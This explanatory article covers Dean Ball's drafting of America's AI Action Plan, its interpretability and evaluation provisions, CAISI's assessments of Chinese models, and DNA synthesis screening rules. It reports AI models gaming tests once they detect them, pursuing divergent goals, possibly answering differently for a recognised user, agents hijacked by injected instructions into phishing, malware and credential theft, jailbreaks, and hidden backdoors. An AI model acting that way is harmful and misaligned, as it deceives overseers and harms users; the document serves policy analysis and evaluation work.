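# Dean Ball at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and America's AI Action Plan (2025)

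## How Ball joined the White House and drafted the plan

Dean Woodley Ball is an American writer on artificial intelligence policy. From mid-April to 11 August 2025 he worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as a senior adviser on AI and other new technologies, and he was the main staff drafter of "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. It is a strategy addressed to federal agencies, and its recommendations range from faster permits for data centres to research into how AI models work internally. The White House counts more than 90 recommended actions, while the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103.

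Ball's four months in government matter because so much of the plan's text passed through him. He had been writing about AI for little more than a year when he arrived, and he was best known for opposing an AI safety bill. The office he joined could not order agencies to act. Yet the plan won praise from people who had expected to dislike it, partly for its sections on AI risk.

### OSTP and the order for a plan

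Congress created OSTP to advise the president on science and technology and to coordinate the agencies that work on them. Its budget is small and hardly grows. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave a few weeks after leaving, Ball said that OSTP has no formal power and controls neither money nor any required step in the policy process. Under most presidents it has had less influence than the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy. Ball said OSTP had 25 or 30 staff when he left, while former employees told him it had about 150 under President Biden.

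OSTP's standing rose after Marco Rubio, who ran both the National Security Council and the State Department, reorganised the council in late May 2025 and much of its technology work passed to OSTP by default. Anything to do with AI went to Ball. He thought OSTP had gained influence inside the White House but lost a powerful ally in arguments with cabinet secretaries.

The plan began with Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. Three days earlier, on his first day back in office, he had rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110. That order had imposed reporting duties on frontier AI developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose models, and led to a long series of agency rules and guidance. Trump's new order required agencies to find and undo what they had done under Biden's.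 It also gave senior White House officials 180 days to produce an action plan, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. OSTP got the lead almost at once. The deadline was 22 July, and the plan came out a day later.

### Ball's views before he joined

Ball spent the first decade of his career at policy think tanks, mostly in management. In January 2024 he started a newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and he later became a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Early on, he criticised SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of large AI models. Hyperdimensional's *Sitemap* (2024) lists "California's Effort to Strangle AI" near the start of the year and "SB 1047 is Amended" in the summer.

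In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024), Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that Congress, not the states, should set the rules for AI models themselves. Ball also objected to the effect of such state laws on openness, and he helped draft a federal bill to override them. In *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, published by From the New World, his co-author Brian Chau called these laws de facto bans on open research and publishing.

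Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who debated SB 1047 with Ball and never fully came round to his view, credits Ball's early attacks with prompting several rounds of revision. That credit is generous, since many others were also lobbying against the bill. Labenz also says that Ball softened his criticism as the text improved, and Ball has said much the same. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, recorded with Labenz as Ball left government, he said he would happily discard much of what he had argued in their first debate. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

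The essay that drew the administration's attention, Hyperdimensional's *Here's What I Think We Should Do*, appeared a week or two after the November 2024 election. In it, Ball argued that nobody yet knew enough about catastrophic AI risk to justify top-down controls on models. He considered alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, a matter for science and engineering. He therefore thought government should first make the leading companies open about what they were doing and get better at measuring what their models could do. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency with no regulatory powers, to do the measuring. NIST already housed the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

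Much of this is recognisable in the plan, whose text is available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), though often in altered form.

| Subject | Ball's essay, November 2024 | The plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing body | Keep it inside NIST, and have it build tests for major risks with the companies | CAISI leads tests of frontier models with the companies |
| NIST's AI risk framework | Replace it with a far narrower document | Delete its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
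| Regulatory sandboxes (relaxed rules for trials) | Use them to help government agencies adopt AI | Set them up for researchers and companies |
| Building permits | Perhaps the most important federal AI priority | New exemptions from environmental review for data centres |
| Export controls | Keep the existing controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Enforce the chip controls harder, and extend the equipment controls to sub-systems |
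| Automated laboratories | Start with materials science, which is safer than biology | Invest across many fields, biology included |
| State AI laws | Congress should override them | Limit AI funding for states whose rules would hinder its use |
| Transparency | A law making the largest AI companies publish their safety policies and the intended behaviour of their models | No counterpart |
| Liability | A federal standard that presumes the user responsible for misuse | No counterpart |

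The overlap makes it very likely that Ball shaped the plan. It is weaker evidence that the ideas were his, because permitting reform and export controls had many advocates in Washington. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also notes that the plan incorporates many recommendations from the public comments.

The plan's omissions are harder to explain. In June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball gave two reasons why the plan contains so little on AI governance. He had kept to what the executive branch could do without new laws, and the range of acceptable opinion on the subject inside the administration was narrow at the time. The first reason explains why the transparency and liability laws are missing, but not why the plan has no reporting duties for frontier companies. In the essay, Ball had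 also urged Trump to keep those duties in whatever order replaced Biden's. That would have taken only a presidential signature, so the omission was presumably political.

### The appointment

Ball says he never applied for a government job and would have published the same essay if Kamala Harris had won. People about to join the administration read it and got in touch. Through them he met Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice to direct OSTP, who asked whether he would join.

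Because OSTP has little money of its own, many of its staff stay attached to another agency, a university or a nonprofit while they work there. After Ball received the offer, arranging this took months. (His biography on the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dean Woodley Ball* page also lists a post as strategic adviser for AI at the National Science Foundation, which would fit that pattern.) Then everything was settled within a week or two. He learned that he had the job on what turned out to be his last day at Mercatus, and started the following Monday. He told his readers in Hyperdimensional's *Take Off*, noting that he had published 75 essays in 16 months and would now have to stop publishing regularly.

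Before starting, Ball wrote himself a letter about the risks of the job. One was that he would drift from the facts towards the institution's internal logic. He advises others who take such posts to arrive with their policy ideas already worked out, because they will have no time to develop any.

### Drafting and clearance

He seems to have followed that advice. He estimated that by late April, two or three weeks after he arrived, the plan was between two-thirds and three-quarters of the way to its published form. He said that most of the research behind it predated his time in the White House, and that notes he had made in February, while drafting for the government's public request for information, were already "pretty close". However, OSTP had held the assignment for nearly three months before he came, and he claims to have held the pen for "the vast majority" of the process, so colleagues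 may have worked on the plan before he arrived.

The request for information, which OSTP issued with the National Science Foundation, drew about 10,000 comments. Ball read many of them. He found many very helpful and some extremely useful, including specific proposals on power for data centres, a subject he was still learning about. Groups representing dairy farmers wrote in, and he considered a section on agriculture but dropped it because he lacked recommendations he felt sure of. He estimates that he met hundreds of people outside government, perhaps more than a thousand, in the run-up to the plan.

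After April the work was mostly clearance, the White House term for getting agencies to approve a text that affects them. Ordinarily the White House convenes every agency with a stake in a policy, sends them all the full draft and collects their comments. With permission from his superiors, Ball divided the draft by objective instead. The plan has thirty objectives, grouped into three pillars. Each objective has a short explanation followed by bullet points, most of which name the agency that should act. An agency received only the objectives in which it appeared or had an obvious interest. It saw every bullet under an objective even if only one named it, so that it knew what else the objective covered. The Commerce Department, which appears throughout the plan, saw nearly all of it. Ball likens the result to 20 or even 40 small clearance processes running in parallel.

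White House offices got the full draft about a month before release and could comment on any of it. Agencies saw the full text only at the very end, and even then Ball asked them to approve only their own bullets.

He kept the group small because he did not want career officials he had never met commenting on subjects outside their work, and he thought that drafting by committee would have killed some of the more unusual ideas. He also feared leaks. He said officials often leak a draft on purpose to kill a controversial proposal, because senior people read about it in the newspapers, become alarmed and drop it. A public draft would have carried the same danger while trade talks and negotiations in Congress were under way.

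Drafting the plan gave Ball a further advantage. Agencies' comments often contradict one another, and in practice whoever controls the document chooses between them. Splitting the draft strengthened his position, because for most of the process few people outside the White House could see how the parts fitted together.

Drafting the plan also gave Ball control over its emphasis. Under one recommendation, the Defense Department would make agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. In 2026 Ball said this meant the military commandeering the country's data centres in a crisis, worded so blandly that hardly anyone noticed. He said he had written partly for the same Washington readers at a later date, when they would take advanced AI more seriously and find more in the text.

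Ball's main criticism of the plan a year later was that it reads like three dozen separate objectives and lacks a common strategy. He blamed a lack of time and said that two more months would have let him fix it. The approval process probably contributed too, because agencies approved the text in thirty pieces. Some of the text is poorly integrated. For example, one bullet on national security evaluations appears word for word under two different headings.

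Ball used AI to prepare for the agencies' objections. He described an idea in general terms and had a model play the officials who would receive it, such as a veteran lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission explaining to a young White House aide why the idea would not work. He reckons this could replace the first couple of meetings on a topic. He also used models to learn which existing laws would let an agency act. His evidence that all this saved time is the short schedule, but the small number of people writing the plan may also explain it. Staff cannot use language models on White House computers, a restriction he traced to the Presidential Records Act, the law on preserving White House documents. He says that no draft text went into a model and that no model wrote or edited any of the plan.

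### Recommendations and orders

Ball could take these liberties because the plan is not binding. He calls it a "should" document with no "shalls". McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025) describes it as a set of nonbinding policy goals, and analysts at CSET call its main proposals "just that — proposals". Some bullets open with verbs such as "require" and "mandate", but the president did not sign the plan, and an agency that ignores one of these bullets breaks no rule.

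On the day the plan was released, Trump signed three executive orders that turned recommendations in it into instructions agencies must follow. One set up a programme to export American AI as a complete package of chips, models and applications. Another sped up federal permits for data centres. The third, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set conditions on the language models that agencies buy. Ball says the orders went through ordinary clearance, with every affected agency consulted, and that he thought the friction was worthwhile for legally binding policy.

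He had to rely on persuasion for everything else. Between late April and July he visited agencies to win over their leaders, and he says none of them was surprised by the plan's requests. It also helped that the president, the vice president and five cabinet secretaries presented the plan together at its launch.

### Who wrote it

The plan's introduction is signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology; David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. Some early reporters assumed that the signatories had written the plan. In *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation*, for Ars Technica, Edwards (2025) wrote that Kratsios and Sacks "crafted the plan".

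Ball's biographies call him the plan's "primary staff drafter". "I wrote the plan," he told Statecraft, while explaining how he divided it up for clearance. But he told The Cognitive Revolution that he was not its single author, that many people contributed a lot, and that a very small number of them drove the text. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank he rejoined in August, credits him with a key role. News outlets with no stake in the matter describe his role similarly. MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI* says he "played a large role" in developing the plan, and POLITICO's *An exit interview with Trump's AI policy adviser* (2025) says he "helped write" it.

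These descriptions are compatible, because senior officials in any government sign and answer for what their staff write. "Primary staff drafter" accurately describes someone who writes a text that superiors can change, and the resemblance to the 2024 essay supports it. The evidence for how the drafting worked is weaker. The estimate for late April, the divided circulation and the simulated objections all come from Ball, in interviews with hosts who liked him. Statecraft's host had been on a trivia team with him, and Labenz thought him perhaps the best person the administration could plausibly have picked. Independent reports confirm that he had a large part in the writing but don't describe how the clearance worked. Nothing in the published text contradicts his version, and he volunteered details that don't make him look especially good, such as the sections he ran out of time to write.

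### Reception

The plan got a better response than Ball had expected. He had thought the press would call it reckless and critics would attack it both for worrying too much about risk and for worrying too little. Labenz thought it might be the best-received policy of Trump's second term, and noted that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had endorsed it.

Specialists approved of some parts and doubted others. On the day the plan appeared, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated it in *Noteworthy* (2025). Michael Depp called the proposal to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points "a great first step". Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between proclaiming American "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, when foreign governments already worried about depending on it. Caleb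 Withers suggested that civil servants would find it hard to decide whether a language model was free of ideological bias.

Business leaders responded more warmly. The White House gathered a long list of endorsements, archived by The American Presidency Project, in which the head of the software company Box called the plan "quite strong". The White House chose which endorsements to include, so the list is weak evidence of wider opinion. Edwards reported that some critics considered the whole plan a favour to Big Tech.

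The good reviews gave the document prestige inside the administration, which Ball had not planned for. In his last two or three weeks, he noticed many more officials asking for OSTP's view and saying they were keen to carry out their part.

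## Interpretability research and model evaluations in the plan

Some of the strongest praise for the plan went to the parts closest to AI safety. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, puts federal testing of frontier models for national security risks first and interpretability second. Both address the same difficulty, which is that nobody can tell how a language model will behave by reading its code, because developers train it on huge amounts of text instead of programming it line by line. Interpretability researchers look inside the model for the causes of its behaviour, while evaluators give it tasks and record what it does.

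### The military case for interpretability

One of the plan's thirty objectives covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Control means keeping an AI system's behavior within what its operators intend. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail.

According to the plan, engineers know in general how language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes a system's behaviour hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. Breakthroughs in interpretability would let the United States make fuller use of AI in its most sensitive national security work.

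Three recommended actions follow:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's agency for high-risk research, would lead a technology programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.
- The forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal research spending, would give the three fields priority.
- Several agencies and academic partners would organise a hackathon in which university researchers test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws.

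The premises also apply well beyond the military. A hospital, for example, needs to know why a model gave the answer it did. But the military argument had advantages in 2025. Officials could accept it without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe, and it placed the work at an agency with a research budget. It also presented work on a safety concern as a way to speed up adoption, which Ball described as the theme of every item in the plan.

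The argument also gives little reason to study a model that nobody wants to use for dangerous work. It doesn't mention a possibility that worries many safety researchers, that a model might pursue its own aims and conceal them. Nor does it include any requests or requirements for the companies that own the models.

Ball gave a fuller explanation to The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz had said he would want any problem of models deceiving their users solved before he went into combat with one. Ball thought weapons were the easier case, because the Defense Department is used to specifying how hardware must perform before adopting it. He was more interested in models that sift the enormous amount of information the government collects and present decisions to officials. He said that OpenAI's o3 could tell it was talking to someone who had worked on AI policy at the White House, and that nobody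 knew whether this changed its answers, which "seems important to understand really well."

This argument is better than the one in the plan because it identifies a fault that ordinary testing could easily miss. An official who relies on a model's summary because there is too much to read can't easily tell if the summary is slanted. Ball said Biden's officials had also been interested in interpretability, and he compared being surprised by this to being surprised that both parties use the concept of interest rates.

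Five days after the release, the American Enterprise Institute's *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* (2025) put interpretability first among the high-stakes gaps it accused the plan of overlooking. The plan's text doesn't support that charge, since it gives interpretability its own objective and three actions, and the article later acknowledges the DARPA partnership. The article also makes a narrower complaint, that the recommendations are modest for the size of the risk and lack urgency. This is fair, because the objective has no funding or deadline, and the hackathon has five federal bodies attached to it but no leader.

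### What became of the three actions

Ten months after the plan, on 1 June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced a joint programme with the National Science Foundation, in close collaboration with CAISI, the combination the plan had proposed. DARPA quotes the relevant recommendation word for word in the programme's research agenda and says that it also drew on conversations with the plan's authors. Eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies had met in January 2026 to agree on research problems. The agenda lists 15 of these for university teams to work on, with access to the companies' models and computing power.

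DARPA argues that these problems need public money because they have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies neglect them. That is only partly true of interpretability, which several AI companies fund themselves, and DARPA says it wants to complement their work. One of the problems is moving from correlation to cause. Many current methods can show that a feature inside a model mattered to an answer, but military users would need to know which mechanism produced the decision and how it would behave under stress. Another is explaining, without access to the model's internals, failures that emerge only after a long series of steps. A third is automating explanations, which risks producing fluent accounts that do not match what the model did.

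The agenda's section on control also addresses a worry missing from the plan's own argument, that AI systems may learn goals that diverge from what their operators want. It calls for secure enclosures built on the assumption that the AI agent inside may be untrustworthy, and warns that capable agents can game a test once they learn they are in one. So the plan's military argument ended up supporting much of what safety researchers would have asked for anyway.

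The research had barely started by late August 2026. DARPA had received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could offer. The programme's forum, described in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, had 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results. Ball had expected DARPA to make a "quite significant investment" in these problems, but DARPA's announcement gives no budget, so it is hard to tell whether the agency has done so.

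OSTP does not appear to have published the research strategy. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), the office invited comments on the strategy in April 2025 and intended it to cover the next three to five years. In September 2025, Kratsios and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, sent agencies a memo on research priorities that partly serves as a substitute. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that the memo's AI priorities included interpretability, controllability and steerability. That gives agencies a reason to fund the work, though the memo also covers quantum science, nuclear energy and space exploration. The Wilson Center's account of the plan's first year does not mention the hackathon.

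### Three uses of evaluations

The plan has more to offer on evaluations, which appear under several objectives and serve three different purposes.

| Purpose | Who tests | What they test | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping agencies and regulators apply existing law | Each agency, using guidance from NIST and CAISI | Whether a system suits the agency's work and complies with the law | Whatever existing law already provides |
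| Finding dangers in American frontier models | CAISI, with the developers and other expert agencies | Risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Nothing specified |
| Examining Chinese and other adversaries' models | CAISI, joined by national security agencies for the security tests | Censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models; security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour | Publication "as appropriate" for the censorship tests; nothing specified for security |

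The plan does not require developers to submit models for testing. CAISI is to test American systems "in partnership with" the companies that make them, so in practice the companies decide what it can test. Nothing in the plan would delay the release of a model that turned out to be very good at helping someone build a weapon. Bullock hoped the government would have the personnel, expertise and authorities to guard against such risks. The plan calls for agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, but it creates no new authority.

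Testing AI models can be useful even if the government has no power to stop their release. The plan's stated reason for examining American models is that they are ahead, so the risks they pose today probably preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. On that view, the tests give the government early warning, which it can use to strengthen its defences.

Ball's remarks to The Cognitive Revolution help explain why the plan sets no pass mark. He expected governments to be bad at defining good AI safety because companies know so much more than officials do. After working at the White House, he said, he did not know "tremendously more" than Labenz about what went on inside the leading companies. He put more hope in private standards, and gave the example of a start-up developing them to insure AI systems. But his argument only justifies leaving out the pass mark, because officials' lack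 of knowledge is a reason to make companies share their models and test results.

Evaluations for agencies and regulators attracted less attention, but they could matter more in the long run because regulators already have enforcement powers. The plan asks only that regulators "explore" using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. The early results are mostly technical groundwork. NIST lists a publication on the statistics of evaluating language models and another on monitoring systems after deployment. CAISI also signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI that agencies obtain through its USAi service. That agreement comes closer than the other follow-up work to connecting a test result to a decision.

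### What CAISI found in Chinese models

The tests of Chinese models have produced the most public results. CAISI published five assessments of them between September 2025 and July 2026, using American models only for comparison. One likely reason is that most of the Chinese models were open-weight, so CAISI could download them and run them on its own terms, whereas it needs a company's cooperation to test a closed American model properly. Some companies evidently do cooperate, since for one of the five assessments CAISI and its British counterpart ran closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

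The first assessment came out on 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When evaluators used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

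Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the evaluation to the plan and said it showed that "American AI dominates". Later assessments were less favorable.

By May 2026 CAISI had a better way to measure the gap. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), it borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

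pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives each model a single score, even though some tasks are much harder than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, that gap means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

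CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of benchmarks, since CAISI had fixed its list in advance and included tests that were not public. This is a good argument for having a government tester, because a buyer who relied on the company's figures would have overrated the model. But the same assessment found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in September 2025 CAISI had found American models cheaper. That CAISI also published the less welcome result is some evidence of its independence at that point.

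The gap looked smaller again in July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the model, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. It matched an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cyber ability. It also appeared to resist hijacking and attempts to bypass its safeguards better than the other Chinese open-weight models, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards.

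The fifth assessment was a preliminary test of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was carried out jointly with the UK AI Security Institute and published within a week of the model's release. The evaluators asked the model to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies. The model's safeguards did not stop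 it from attempting the attacks.

Censorship varies greatly with the language of the question. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) found that this earlier Moonshot model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. An American business using the model in English would therefore see much less agreement with these talking points than the Chinese-language figure suggests.

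NIST's summaries of the five assessments report no backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger), although the plan called for CAISI to consider the possibility. This is weak evidence that the models have none, because a model with a backdoor can behave normally until the trigger appears, and a tester who does not know the trigger may never find the backdoor. Progress in interpretability would help by letting testers search inside the model.

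### How the government uses the tests, and who controls CAISI

The Wilson Center took the series of reports as proof that CAISI had a working evaluation function. But it found no public evidence of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI, protect critical infrastructure or make other decisions. It suggested that this could be because the AI industry is confused about what benchmarks mean. A simpler explanation is that the plan never told any agency to act on the findings.

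In June 2026, according to the Wilson Center, the administration temporarily limited foreigners' access to a new Anthropic system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. The administration relied on export law for this restriction, using legal power that did not come from the plan.

President Trump also signed an executive order on advanced AI that month. By October the administration had a framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, and CAISI had a role in it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Companies still had a lot of discretion. In September Trump had asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration had not said how it would check compliance.

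CAISI itself was in trouble. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and it had not resumed by November.

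Meanwhile, control of the centre was moving towards the White House. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. The Associated Press then reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to one of its offices informally.

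Critics fear that officials close to the president could soften findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Neither news report gives an example of an altered result. But outsiders could check CAISI's work only because it published its methods and scores, including those that did not suit the Commerce Secretary. Without publication, they cannot tell whether the new arrangement affects the findings.

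## Biosecurity and open models in the plan

CAISI's tests might show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the plan gives nobody the power to block that model's release. Its main safeguard is a later check, when the person tries to obtain DNA. The plan also encourages American developers to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Whether these two policies are compatible depends on how good the DNA checks are, and the new federal rules for those checks will not take full effect until October 2027.

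### Why the plan acts when someone orders DNA

A virus is little more than genetic code in a protein shell, so anyone building one from scratch needs that code in physical form. Biologists often order the DNA or RNA sequence they want from a company that makes it. Some laboratories now make DNA themselves with benchtop synthesizers.

AI models mostly help with other parts of the work. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, they can help users search the literature, reason through laboratory protocols and do without know-how that used to take decades to acquire. As knowledge becomes easier to get, checks on physical material become more useful. An order also shows who the customer is and what they want. For that reason, *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy published by the Institute for Progress in June 2026, calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene.

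To screen an order, the supplier, or a specialist firm working for it, checks who the customer is and searches the requested sequence for "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A match can be innocent, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to order part of a dangerous virus. But if the customer can't explain the order, the supplier can refuse it and alert the authorities.

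The first of the plan's two main proposals would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy from gene synthesis suppliers with robust sequence screening and customer checks. The government would enforce this instead of relying on "voluntary attestation", a supplier's own statement that it follows the rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar case that month in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), which blamed self-attestation under Biden for "dangerous gaps" and called for outside assessors to audit suppliers and try to trick them.

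Under the second proposal, OSTP would bring government and industry together to work out how suppliers could share data on suspicious customers. Suppose a company turns away someone who asks for part of a dangerous virus and gives the address of a laboratory that doesn't exist. That person can go to a second company with a better cover story, and staff there won't know to look harder unless the first company has shared its suspicion. Companies have reasons to hesitate, since they would be giving customers' details to competitors and might blacklist an innocent scientist over a clerical error, which is presumably why the plan wanted OSTP to convene them.

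### The long wait for a new screening policy

For years the government only advised suppliers to screen. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the first federal guidance to 2010 and a revised version, also voluntary, to 2023. Biden's Executive Order 14110 then tied screening to federal money. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that attested to screening.

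On 5 May 2025, a few weeks after Ball joined OSTP, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework, with the deadline falling less than two weeks after the plan's release. The plan's first biosecurity proposal therefore overlapped with work the president had already ordered. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, Trump's order, like Biden's, made federal funding conditional on using suppliers that screen.

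OSTP missed the deadline, and for more than a year it was unclear which rules applied. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* treats Trump's order as canceling the funding requirement, but the Wilson Center wrote in August 2026 that the 2024 framework applied to federal life sciences funding. The Wilson Center is probably right formally, because an order to replace a policy does not cancel it. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. According to Legis1 (2026), even the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, could not determine in July 2026 whether they had done so, and universities trying to comply were probably no better informed.

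In an audit dated 27 August 2026, the Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement with the enforcement mechanisms the plan had requested. It also found no data-sharing scheme convened by OSTP, though it acknowledged that some work might not be public.

Ten weeks later, on 5 November, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), which made the first of these findings out of date. The policy replaces the 2024 framework and takes effect in stages.

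| Subject | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own attestation | NIST verifies the screening systems, and the health department keeps a public list of approved suppliers |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
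| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Buyers without federal funding | Outside the requirement | Outside the requirement |

Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. They must also keep screening records for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

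The policy goes well beyond requiring attestation. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to police their own laboratories. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. These measures are very close to what the plan proposed, but the White House issued the policy under Executive Order 14292, so it might well have appeared without the plan.

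Progress on data sharing is harder to see. Under the new policy, suppliers and screeners report to the government, not to other suppliers. In the example above, the second company could still be unaware of what the first had reported about the customer, unless the authorities passed the report on or both companies used the same screener.

### Buyers and methods the policy does not reach

The funding condition does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone. But as NTI points out, a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to bear the cost of screening, and companies that do screen have to compete with it. The policy encourages screening of all orders but includes no way to enforce it.

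Three specialists welcomed the policy but pointed out other weaknesses in comments to the journal *Science*, which 王 (2026) summarised in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder, but warned that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, not the many older ones still in use, and that people can alter a pathogen's DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

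Congress could deal with private buyers by regulating the suppliers themselves. In February 2026, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, announced a bill from Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), directs the Commerce Secretary to write the regulations. The House has its own bipartisan bill. Neither had passed by mid-November, when NTI urged their sponsors to merge them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. A law would be harder to undo than the new policy, which a later president can revise.

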